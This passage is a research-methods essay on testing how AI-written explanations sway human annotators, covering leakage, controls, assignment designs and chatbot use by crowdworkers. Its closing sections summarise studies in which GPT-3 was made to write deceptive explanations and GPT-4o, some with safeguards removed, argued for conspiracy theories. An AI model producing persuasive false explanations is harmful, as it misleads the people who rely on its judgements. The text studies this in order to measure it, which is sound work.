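The published accounts of the experiment partly disagree. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* reports that screeners given only the AI's recommendations selected better proposals, as rated by external judges, than either unaided screeners or those also given rationales. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both AI conditions beat unaided screening and that rationales increased compliance but did not improve quality. In an interview with the Foster School of Business, *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux says that AI assistance improved screening overall, with or without explanations.

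The most recent account, Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), is consistent with the earliest. It quotes the researchers as finding that bare recommendations improve decision quality and narrative explanations do not. According to Wright, the explanations also substantially increased the number of proposals that screeners rejected but an independent expert panel would have advanced.

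In all three versions of the research, rationales made screeners more compliant but did not improve their decisions over a bare recommendation. The versions differ on whether screeners with rationales did better than screeners with no recommendation at all. A labelling project needs a separate estimate and margin of error for that second comparison, because it shows whether explanations waste some of the model's benefit or cancel it.

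Adding reasons to a label can help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with one of four kinds of AI support. With the model's answer alone, participants were right 62.5% of the time when the model was right and 27.5% when it was wrong. An LLM's explanation raised these figures to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. In the terms used earlier, the gain was large and the loss was negative, because participants became better at catching the model's mistakes. Explanations by human experts raised overall accuracy only to 55.5%.

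Another task in the same research produced a result that has had more attention. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people caught 16.2% of the model's errors when they saw its explanation and 37.5% when they saw its estimated probability of being right. The first version of the research treated this as evidence of a "Persuasion Paradox", but the August 2026 revision reports that differences in error-catching across the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). SmarterArticles interprets the two tasks as showing that explanations help when readers can check them, which fits the LSAT because everything needed for the answer is on the page.

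The 16.2% and 37.5% also come from conditions that differ in two ways. Replacing an explanation with a probability removes text and adds a number, and either change could have helped people catch errors. Comparing people who see the model's answer and explanation with people who see only the answer would show the explanation's effect.

### An early test with the label hidden

The MIT Solve study had no group that saw reasons without a recommendation. *Closing the Loop* (Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of that condition. Eleven volunteers, four of them legal experts, read the captions of 200 Instagram posts and decided whether each post was sponsored. Seven people labelled the posts without help and eight with explanations, so four did both. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, each of which listed a few "key indicators" from the caption, such as a brand's name, and then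 gave a sentence or two of reasoning. GPT-3.5 also predicted a label for every post, but the annotators never saw these predictions.

The group with explanations agreed unanimously on a larger share of the posts, by 8 percentage points, and labelled more of them as sponsored (59.8%, against 54.6%). Bertaglia and colleagues also report better accuracy, but they could measure it only on posts that disclosed a sponsor with a hashtag such as #ad. There were about 30 of these, so the rise from 90.6% to 93.8% amounts to one post.

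Bertaglia and colleagues checked whether the explanations had steered people by comparing each group's majority labels with GPT-3.5's hidden predictions. Agreement was 85.5% without explanations and 90.5% with them. Among the four people who labeled posts under both conditions, it rose from 78.5% without explanations to 87% with them. The two legal experts without explanations matched the predictions on 77.5% of posts, and the two with explanations matched on 92%, but these were different people, and such small groups can differ for many reasons.

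Any explanation-only test should check against a hidden prediction, but the way Bertaglia and colleagues interpret the figures is less convincing. They treat a rise in agreement as a sign of bias only if it clearly exceeds the rise in posts labelled "sponsored". By this rule, they find bias only among the four repeat annotators, whose share of "sponsored" labels hardly changed. But they had instructed GPT-3.5 to favour "sponsored" in uncertain cases. Annotators who followed its reasoning would therefore also label more posts as sponsored, so a rise in that share is an expected effect of the influence and can't be used as an alternative explanation for the rise in agreement.

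Every group with explanations was closer to GPT-3.5's predictions than its counterpart without them, by 5 to 14.5 points. The 200 posts had no gold labels, so it is harder to say whether this was bias. GPT-3.5's scores on a larger set of posts imply that human annotators had labelled about a third of its "sponsored" predictions as not sponsored, so labels closer to its predictions were not necessarily more accurate.

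### How an explanation gives away its label

Even when the model's label is hidden, annotators can often infer it from the explanation. In the example that Bertaglia and colleagues print, the explanation mentions a discount code and a link to a shopping platform, and states that the code indicates a partnership, which makes GPT-3.5's label obvious. Because of this problem, called label leakage, an "explanation-only" group may in practice be seeing both a label and an explanation.

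Wording like "indicates a partnership" is the most obvious source of leakage and the easiest to edit out. The choice of facts is harder to fix because an explanation that mentions only the discount code suggests "sponsored" even if it contains no conclusion. Format can also reveal the model's label. If a model writes three sentences when it classifies a comment as hateful and one when it doesn't, an annotator may unconsciously learn the pattern after a hundred items.

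Bertaglia and colleagues recognised that their explanations might imply the label but did not measure how often they did. To measure this, researchers can show the explanations without the items to people who aren't otherwise in the study and ask which label each text supports. Asking which label is correct is a different question, because a reader who distrusts an explanation may choose a different label from the one it supports. The raw leakage score is the share of answers that match the model's label.

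The raw score needs correcting for chance, as agreement between annotators does, and the easiest way is to test equal numbers of explanations for each label. Suppose there are 50 for each of two labels and readers guess 90 of the 100 correctly. Chance would give 50, so

leakage = (90 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.8

on a scale where 0 means that readers are guessing blindly and 1 means that the text always reveals its label. With balanced labels this is the same as Cohen's kappa between the readers' guesses and the model's labels. (These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.)

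Some leakage comes from the item itself. If an explanation quotes "#ad", the quotation reveals the label no matter who selected it. Giving a second set of readers only the quotations shows how much the model's own wording adds. If readers of the full explanations guess 90 of the 100 labels correctly and readers of the quotations guess 75, the model's commentary accounts for the other 15.

A text classifier can predict the model's label from the explanation more cheaply than people can. It needs to be trained on one set of items and tested on another, so that memorizing the posts doesn't raise its score. A language model can also make the guesses without training. An automatic test can cover every explanation in a large project, but it may detect patterns that people would miss, such as small differences in length. Human guesses are therefore the better measure of what an annotator knows on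 first reading. If the classifier scores high and people score low, annotators might still learn the patterns over a long session.

A high leakage score doesn't invalidate an explanation-only test, but it changes what the result means. In the invented two-by-two table, naming the label added only 6 points to the explanation's effect. With leakage of 0.8, this is probably because most annotators already knew the label. The same 6 points would suggest something different if leakage were near zero, namely that the model's label has little influence on annotators once they have seen its reasons.

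It is usually better to vary leakage than to try to eliminate it, because a text that gives no hint of which label it supports no longer argues for any label. This can be done by writing two versions of each explanation, one with its verdict-like phrases and one without, and randomly choosing which version an annotator sees. Comparing explanations that happen to leak a lot with others that leak little is less reliable, because clear-cut items tend to produce both strong wording and high agreement.

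### Evidence without an argument

An explanation usually combines evidence, from the item or elsewhere, with an argument about what the evidence means, and the two-by-two design does not separate their effects. An evidence-only condition keeps the quotations, links or highlighted words and removes the sentences that connect them to a label. The difference in results between this condition and the explanation-only condition is the effect of the argument.

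This condition is worth including because it may turn out to be the better procedure. All eight annotators who saw explanations in the sponsored-posts study said that the highlighted words and phrases had helped them, but only three said the same of the reasoning. Bertaglia and colleagues note that much simpler software could supply such highlights. People are poor judges of what influenced them, so these answers don't establish that this condition is better, but they are consistent with what *Human-AI Complementarity* found when annotators saw evidence without a verdict.

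In the evidence-only condition, the model still chooses what to show, and that choice can steer annotators even without an argument. To test for this, a project can add a group that sees evidence selected by a fixed rule, such as the five previous messages in the thread. If annotators give the model's label more often when the model selects the evidence than when the rule does, some of the model's influence comes from its selection.

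### A neutral text of equal length

An explanation also gives annotators more to read. They may slow down and notice more, or run short of time and read the item less carefully. Seeing AI-written text might also make the task feel partly done. To separate these effects from the effect of the reasoning, a project can show another group a neutral text that gives no reasons for any label, such as a paraphrase of the item or a reminder of how the guidelines define each category. This text would have the same length and position on the screen as the explanation, and the same notice that an AI wrote it.

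Suppose 34% of annotators give the model's label when shown a neutral text, compared with 30% without an explanation and 50% with one in the invented table. Then 4 of the explanation's 20 points would come from having more text to read and 16 from the reasons. The effect of extra text could also be negative. If extra reading makes people more careful, it should move them toward the model's label where the model is right and away from it where the model is wrong, which is another reason to analyse those items separately.

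The MIT Solve experiment shows why this control matters. Screeners had a countdown of two and a half minutes per proposal, and those with rationales took no longer than the others. A 200-word rationale takes most of a minute to read at ordinary speed, so anyone who read it in full had about a third less time for the proposal. Some of the 12-point effect on subjective criteria might come from screeners following GPT-4 because they hadn't read enough of the proposal to disagree. The lack of a similar effect on objective criteria counts against this explanation, but a group given recommendations and 200 words of neutral text would have tested it directly.

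If a project will always display the model's label, the useful comparison is between a label with an explanation and a label with a neutral text, because any paragraph beside a label might make the label look better supported than it is.

Writing a neutral text is harder than it sounds. A paraphrase that describes a post as "a promotion for a fashion brand" more or less labels it, and a reminder with four sentences on hate speech and one on harmless speech nudges annotators to look for hate speech. The leakage test will catch most such problems before annotators see the texts. In this test, readers try to guess the model's label from the neutral text alone. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the text needs rewriting.

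## Assigning annotators and ordering the work

After choosing the conditions, researchers have to decide who labels which items under each condition, and in what order. Annotators differ in strictness and items differ in difficulty, and a careless assignment can make either difference look like an effect of the explanations. Four designs are common.

| Design | What it controls | Main cost or risk |
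|---|---|---|
| Different annotators in each condition | Explanations can't affect the unassisted labels | Differences between people add noise, so it needs the most annotators |
| Same annotator, different items | Each annotator's strictness | Explanations can affect the unassisted items that come after them |
| Same item before and after assistance | Strictness and the item's difficulty | People revise some answers anyway, and the first answer may hold them back |
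| Crossover with randomised order | Strictness, practice and tiredness | What people learn in an assisted block stays with them |

Using **different annotators** for each condition is the simplest design, and usually the safest if annotators are plentiful. Software should assign them at random as they arrive, with every condition open at the same time. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 workers in three countries through Prolific, a site for recruiting paid research participants. Prolific had almost twice as many active workers in the United States as in Britain, but 71% of the sample was British, partly because the survey opened during the British morning. A project that ran unassisted labelling one morning and assisted labelling that evening could end up comparing mostly British annotators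 with mostly American ones. Annotators who work for the same company also talk to each other. Setting up a separate messaging group for each condition, as Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) did in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, is an easy precaution.

If the same annotator labels some items with explanations and others without, the analyst can compare each person's assisted and unassisted labels. The Wisconsin bail experiment used this design and randomized which cases came with a recommendation. For labelling, it helps to use two lists so that every item has labels from both conditions. Half the annotators get items 1–50 with explanations and 51–100 without, and the other half get the reverse.

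A **crossover** puts the two conditions in separate blocks and randomises which comes first. This stops practice and tiredness from favouring either condition. It suits projects with only a few qualified annotators, provided the analyst checks for carry-over.

### Why before-and-after designs need a second look without help

In a before-and-after design, annotators label an item alone, see the assistance, then label the item again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then read an AI's prediction and explanation, showed they had read it by picking out the features the AI had highlighted, and gave a final prediction and confidence rating.

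Annotators sometimes change their minds just because they have read an item twice. If everyone sees an explanation on the second reading, the analyst will wrongly attribute those changes to the explanation. To separate the two effects, some annotators can be randomly assigned to do the second reading without one.

Here is an invented example with 100 judgements in each group, where m is the label that the explanation supports.

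| | Second look with explanation | Second look without |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was m | 40 | 40 |
| Changed to m | 15 | 8 |
| Changed from m to something else | 3 | 3 |
| Final answer was m | 52 | 45 |

With the explanation, the share choosing m rises by 12 points. Without it, the share still rises by 5, so

influence = (52 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 7 points

About half of the 15 changes to m would have happened anyway. The Delaware news study had no such group, so nobody can correct its result this way.

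The correction can also raise the estimate. On items the model gets wrong, careful rereading should move people away from m. If assisted annotators move 4 points toward m while the second-look group moves 3 points away from it, the influence is 7 points, so the uncorrected figure of 4 is too low.

Both groups need the same invitation to revise, because "you may now change your answer" can make annotators think their first answer was wrong. This effect may be stronger when nothing new has appeared on the screen. Showing the second-look group the neutral text described earlier, at the same length as the explanation, makes the two groups' conditions more alike.

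### What a forced first answer changes

Collecting a first answer lets the analyst see who switched and from which label. But it may also make annotators less likely to follow the explanation than if they had seen it straight away, because someone who has already clicked "not hateful" must reverse that decision to follow it.

Several findings fit this idea. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports that people judging whether transcripts contained lies switched to an AI's guess less often when they were confident in their own. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice far from their first judgement, but also one in which clinicians moved toward an algorithm's estimate despite strong initial disagreement. None of this proves that giving a first answer reduces switching, since confident people might ignore the AI whether they answer before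 or after seeing its guess.

Testing the idea requires randomising the order. Fogliato (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, did this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who saw an AI's findings on X-rays either from the start or after making a provisional decision. A labelling project can do the same by adding a group that sees the item and explanation together and answers once. Suppose 56% of that group choose m, compared with 40% of the unaided first answers in the table. The explanation's influence is then 16 points when it appears at once, more than twice the 7 points measured when annotators had to answer first. A project that normally shows the explanation immediately should use the 16-point estimate.

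Compulsory reading checks may cause a test to overstate the influence of explanations. They make annotators pick out an explanation's main points, but in ordinary work annotators can skip the explanation.

### Carry-over into unassisted labels

Carry-over occurs when earlier assisted items affect how the same annotator labels later ones. Suppose the guidelines for a hate-speech project don't say whether jokes count, and the model's explanations are always written as if they do. After reading fifty explanations, an annotator may conclude that jokes count and keep labelling them as hateful on items shown without explanations. These unassisted labels then resemble the model's, which makes the explanations look less influential than they are.

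The effect on a crossover is easy to calculate from the earlier invented figures, in which 30% of annotators choose the model's label unassisted and 50% choose it with an explanation. Suppose carry-over adds 9 points to the unassisted rate when the unassisted block follows an assisted one.

| Order | First block | Second block | Assisted minus unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, then assisted | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
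| Assisted, then unassisted | 50% | 39% | 11 points |

Averaging the two orders gives 15.5 points, although the true influence is 20. Comparing only the first blocks gives the right answer, 50 − 30 = 20, but it discards half the data and no longer compares each annotator with themselves. A break between blocks, which in a drug trial lets the drug leave the body, may not help much here because annotators who have learned a rule may keep applying it.

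Mixing assisted and unassisted items at random is even riskier, because almost every unassisted item comes after some assisted ones. Before-and-after designs have the same problem, though less obviously. When annotators give their supposedly unassisted first answer to the twentieth item, they have already seen nineteen explanations.

To detect carry-over, a project can place unassisted items before and after the assisted block, and have a comparison group label everything unassisted. If the share of labels matching the model's rises from 30% to 42% in the assisted group and from 30% to 33% in the comparison group, then

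carry-over = (42 − 30) − (33 − 30) = 9 points

The comparison group is necessary because annotators' standards can drift even without a model's influence. The items in the final block must be new to the annotators, and which items go first and which go last should be chosen at random. The model has to label all of them in advance, without the annotators seeing its labels.

Items reveal the most about carry-over when the model applies the guidelines differently from most people. Schroeder and colleagues picked four excerpts with very high agreement as test questions, which is a good way to find annotators who have misunderstood the task. Such items would reveal little about carry-over, because nearly everyone gives them the same label anyway.

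Existing studies tend to have either the comparison group or the earlier measurement, but not both. Xu and colleagues had a comparison group in their study of 78 professional annotators, who drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur them. One group worked without AI, another corrected boxes from a "restrained" AI that marked only faces it detected with high confidence, and a third corrected boxes from a "zealous" AI that also marked doubtful ones. After two or three weeks and 24 videos, all three groups annotated another 12 without AI.

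Annotators who had worked with the restrained AI were now slower than both other groups, mainly because of the novices. They also found a smaller share of the faces than those who had worked with the zealous AI, mainly because of the veterans. Xu and colleagues suggest that the restrained AI's annotators had come to accept its missed faces as normal quality. That would resemble learning a lax reading of a guideline. But the groups didn't annotate any videos unassisted at the start, so they may not have begun at the same level. The reported difference in faces found is also between the two assisted groups, so it doesn't show that either had come to differ from people who never had help.

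*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) summarises a study in which people's unaided accuracy on new claims fell over four weeks, even though talking to an AI had improved their judgements while it was available. The study measured accuracy repeatedly but had no comparison group, so the fall could have come from harder claims or boredom rather than the AI.

*Verification Learning Theory* also describes an experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without one. This kind of carry-over, in which people lose practice, should make annotators less accurate in general, whereas learning the model's reading moves them toward the model's labels. The final block is therefore worth checking for accuracy as well as for agreement with the model.

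Good results with assistance don't rule out either problem. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) studied a game in which players who did better with AI help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31).

An older concern was that annotators would accept more suggestions as they grew used to them. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, where 21 students labelled tweets about pandemic measures in two rounds. Seven worked without suggestions, seven saw suggestions from a fixed model, and seven saw suggestions from a model that was retrained on their own labels in the second round. Acceptance barely changed between rounds, from 73% to 72% with the fixed model and from 68% to 69% with the retrained one. This is mildly reassuring, but the groups were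 tiny, the suggestions came without explanations, and no one who saw suggestions later worked without them.

### Early errors, extra work and bonuses

A much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the first few suggestions affect how people treat later ones. (This is Jacob Beck; Tilman Beck led the German study.) 2,784 crowdworkers checked greenhouse-gas figures in ten tables from company reports. For each table, they saw a figure supposedly extracted by an AI and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions by hand to control the errors.

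They randomly varied three factors and measured performance on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

| What varied | The two versions | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the first three suggestions | All right, or all wrong | No clear effect |
| Work needed to reject a suggestion | Mark it incorrect, or also enter the correct figure | With the extra work, people rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right |
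| Payment for accuracy | No bonus, or £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No clear effect |

The result for the first three suggestions is somewhat reassuring for a crossover design, since an early run of errors didn't make people noticeably more suspicious. But that result concerns trust in the AI, and carry-over can also change how annotators interpret the guidelines. The suggestions included no reasoning that could have taught participants a new interpretation, and the session was short, with only ten tables.

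The bonus may have failed because it was small and only one person in ten could win it. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants were already trying hard and were limited by how difficult the task was. The detection rates support this, since participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

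Requiring a correction made people less willing to reject suggestions, so they missed more of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer of the right ones. In a simple comparison, accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it (p = .028), but a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent showed no change.

Accuracy held up partly because of the choice of tables. For one table, from BlackBerry's report, the suggestion was right but only 21% of participants recognised this, so anything that makes people accept more suggestions raises accuracy on that table. With a different mix of tables, the same change in behaviour could have lowered accuracy.

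In a test of explanations, agreeing and disagreeing with the model should take the same amount of work. If an annotator can accept the model's label with one click but must open a menu to choose another, some of the measured influence will come from the extra work of disagreeing.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but rejected more correct suggestions. These patterns remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI more favourably.

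Beck and colleagues emphasise this finding, but they couldn't randomise attitudes, so something else about sceptical people, such as carefulness, might explain it. More than half of the scored suggestions were also wrong, so suspicion helped more than it would have with a good model. A project can still use the finding to assign annotators, by measuring attitudes in advance and then randomising sceptics and enthusiasts separately so that each condition gets a similar mix. Beck and colleagues left a week between the survey and the task so that the questions wouldn't influence the work. Only 39% of those surveyed completed the task, so a project that copies this design should recruit extra people.

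The experiment had no unassisted group, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed anyone's answers. Its software also failed to record the order in which each person saw the tables. The order matters because participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others. Changes like this over a session are the reason to randomise the order, and every project should log the order each annotator sees.

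### When unassisted annotators use a chatbot

An unassisted group may contain people who privately ask a chatbot for the answer. Take the same 30% for people who really work alone and 50% for those with an explanation. If 10% of the unassisted group's labels are copied from a chatbot that gives the model's label 90% of the time, the group's share becomes

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 36%

and the measured influence falls from 20 points to 14. If only 1% of the labels are copied, it falls to 19.4, which hardly matters. (This assumes that annotators who already have an explanation don't also consult a chatbot.)

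*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older crowdwork site, used an LLM to summarise medical research abstracts. About a month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) put the figure at about a third on Prolific for a similar task. Summarising an abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so these first estimates probably overstate how often workers use LLMs for labels that take one click.

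The most direct evidence is much more recent and points to a lower rate. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for conversations that took place during a study. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and the rate did not detectably increase over time. About two-thirds of the workers had used it during a study at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

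About half of the affected submissions involved fixed-form answers, such as choices or ratings. Most labels take this form, but Prolific's LLM detector checks only open-ended answers. The 1% figure could also be too low, because most of these workers used other chatbots whose histories the researchers didn't have.

Rates of likely LLM use differ greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in 2025 and flagged 8% of Prolific participants and 84% of MTurk participants as likely LLM users. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, in a survey with written answers, so it doesn't contradict the 1% of submissions. Some of the MTurk figure may reflect other kinds of bad data, because 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses.

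Programs that complete studies with no person involved are a separate problem that also seems to be concentrated on MTurk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a rate of 16% there. Phelim Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, says the rate was 1% or less on other platforms. Prolific ran the comparison and has an interest in the result.

In a labelling project on Prolific, the average rate of chatbot use is probably not a concern, but heavy users are. One person who labels several hundred items with a chatbot can affect a large share of the labels meant to be unassisted, so it makes sense to limit how many items each annotator can label.

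None of the available checks is reliable alone:

- **Asking people** misses most users. Of 31 workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues caught through strong evidence, such as pasted text from ChatGPT's interface, only 11 admitted it.
- **Copy-and-paste logs** work fairly well for written answers. For labels, they can show that someone copied the item, but they can't detect a screenshot or a phone. Counting how often people leave the page produces many false alarms and also misses many users.
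- **Speed** is a popular warning sign but a doubtful one. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers, and 28 of the 44 who had noticed LLM use cited unusually fast work. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users took longer than other participants (a median of 607 seconds against 372), though the difference wasn't statistically significant.
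- **Prevention** helps somewhat. Veselovsky and colleagues reduced estimated use from 28% to 16% by directly asking people not to use LLMs and showing the text as an image. A vaguer request to use their own words had little effect. Blocking copy-and-paste also removes the evidence that the logs would have provided.

Another option is to include a few items that popular chatbots get wrong and people usually get right. An annotator who repeats the chatbots' mistakes on most of these items is probably using one. But it would be a mistake to remove people from the unassisted group because their labels generally match the model's. Some of them will have chosen those labels without a chatbot, so removing them would lower the group's agreement with the model and exaggerate the influence of the explanations. The safest time to exclude anyone is after an unassisted practice block and before random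 assignment, because the decision then can't depend on the condition.

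## Choosing the items and the explanations, including wrong ones

If a model labels 95% of a project's items correctly, a test on a random sample of the project's items will reveal very little about the ones it gets wrong. In a test of 200 items with five assisted labels each, only about 10 items, and 50 of the 1,000 labels, would involve a wrong explanation. If explanations lowered accuracy by 20 points on those items, there would be about 10 fewer correct labels, which is one point of total accuracy. The damage could be much larger on particular kinds of item, such as sarcastic comments, because a model's errors tend to cluster.

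A test therefore needs more wrong explanations than the model normally produces. Researchers can collect extra items that the model labels incorrectly, have the model write explanations for labels known to be wrong, or choose at random which label each explanation supports.

### Oversampling the model's own errors

A project can oversample errors by having the model label a large pool of items, comparing its labels with gold labels, and building the test from equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Annotators in the test then see the same explanations they would see in practice. However, finding 100 errors from a model that is right 95% of the time requires gold labels for about 2,000 items. Checking only the items where the model changes its answer when run again requires fewer gold labels, but it misses the errors the model makes every time, which may come with the most confident explanations.

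Any result that combines right and wrong items applies only to the test's own mixture. Palod and colleagues made half of their AI answers wrong because "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is rare with a near-perfect model, even if people accept everything. At the acceptance rates given earlier for supporting explanations (74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones), false trust was 58 ÷ (58 + 74), or 44%. If the model had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved identically, false trust would have been

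(0.05 × 58) ÷ (0.05 × 58 + 0.95 × 74) = 4%

The solution is to estimate the gain g and the loss h separately, then put the model's real accuracy into the formula for net change.

Seeing so many errors might also make annotators unusually suspicious. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not noticed which adviser was reliable. Oversampling is therefore fairly safe if annotators don't see the gold labels during the test. (Each participant had only five conversations, and an annotator who works through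 hundreds of items on a familiar subject might notice more.)

### An early experiment with natural errors

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, obtained many natural errors by using hard items. They drew 200 claims, half of them true, from a dataset of claims written to fool readers. GPT-3.5 judged each claim using ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia and explained its verdict. Its verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims.

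In the experiment, 80 crowdworkers in five groups of 16 each checked 20 claims. One group saw only the claims, three also saw the passages, the explanation, or both, and the fifth saw opposing explanations as a remedy. Overall accuracy was 59% with claims alone, 73% with passages, and 74% with explanations. People took about 1 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages. Explanations therefore looked better overall, but not once Si and colleagues split the results by whether GPT-3.5 had been right.

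| What participants saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The unassisted comparison must use the same items. In the first row, people who never saw an explanation were also less accurate on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, because those claims were harder. Subtracting the first row from the third gives a gain of 26 points and a loss of 14. The loss is a rough estimate, since the 35% is based on only about 70 judgements.

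Compared with passages, correct explanations raised accuracy by 8 points and wrong ones lowered it by 19. Accuracy would therefore be the same with either tool if the model were right about 70% of the time (19 ÷ 27), and the two were nearly tied at 78%. If the model were right 95% of the time and the gains and losses stayed the same, accuracy would be almost 7 points higher with explanations, although wrong ones would mislead people just as badly.

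Some of GPT-3.5's wrong explanations were easy to catch. One labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx. Self-contradiction was the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting an explanation (41%). Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining errors harder to spot.

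### Explanations written for wrong labels

If a project has gold labels but the model makes few errors on its own, the project can ask the model to argue for a wrong label, which produces the adversarial helpfulness described earlier. The project can then get a wrong explanation for every item, including those the model would normally label correctly.

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for each news headline, which produced one honest and one deceptive explanation. Participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback on each and could then revise their rating. About half the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a label ("This is TRUE"), while others also saw the explanation.

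The paper reports 1,192 participants, but about half of them rated trivia. The main results come from 589 people, the number given in the version published a year later, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 289 saw only labels and 300 also saw explanations.

In their regression, deceptive labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Everyone received some feedback before their final rating, so these figures are best read as differences between deceptive and honest feedback. Most of the effect came from the labels, and the explanations added nearly half as much as the labels did.

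Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, which is the claim in the title. The evidence for this is weaker, because they had not preregistered the comparison and they measured persuasion as the size of the change in a person's rating. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings lean toward the truth, this difference alone will make deceptive explanations look more persuasive.

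The explanations may also have differed in how specific they were. For a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza", GPT-3 invented a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh in its deceptive explanation. The honest explanation could include only the fact that the organisation had announced no such event. Danry and colleagues checked that honest and deceptive explanations were similar in word count, sentiment, reading level and subjectivity, but none of these measures would detect a difference in specificity.

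### Randomising which label the explanation argues for

The third remedy doesn't need gold labels. For the earlier comment, "He's one of those people", a model writes one explanation arguing that it is hateful and another arguing that it isn't. Software then chooses at random which explanation each annotator sees. In an example with invented numbers, 58 of 100 annotators choose "hateful" after reading the argument for that label, and 28 of 100 do so after reading the argument against it.

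effect of the argument's direction = 58 − 28 = 30 points

Because the assignment is random, any gap beyond chance must come from the explanations. The test doesn't require anyone to decide whether the comment really is hateful.

This figure is the sum of two influences. If 35% of unassisted annotators choose "hateful", the argument for "hateful" has an influence of 58 − 35 = 23 points. The argument for "not hateful" raises the share choosing that label from 65% to 72%, so its influence is 7 points. The unassisted share cancels out when the two are added, so the test can measure their average, 15 points, without an unassisted group. That group is needed to show that one argument has about three times the influence of the other.

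In a full test, every item has both explanations, and each annotator sees only one of them. The analyst then averages the gap over all items. If there are more than two labels, the explanations can support the two most plausible ones.

Without gold labels, the test can show that the real model is able to mislead people, but not how often it would. If the comment has one correct label and each argument moves readers toward the label it supports, one of the arguments must be making readers less accurate.

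In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants picked a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a newer model, GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In the first of three experiments, with the model's safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale when GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the standard model, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The rise and fall did not differ significantly in size with either version of the model.

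Jones and colleagues obtained a similar result with GPT-4.5. In the last conversation of their first experiment, the model persuaded people 76% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 82% of the time when arguing for the wrong one, but the difference was again not significant. The later evidence therefore supports the worry that wrong arguments can persuade about as well as right ones, but not that they persuade better.

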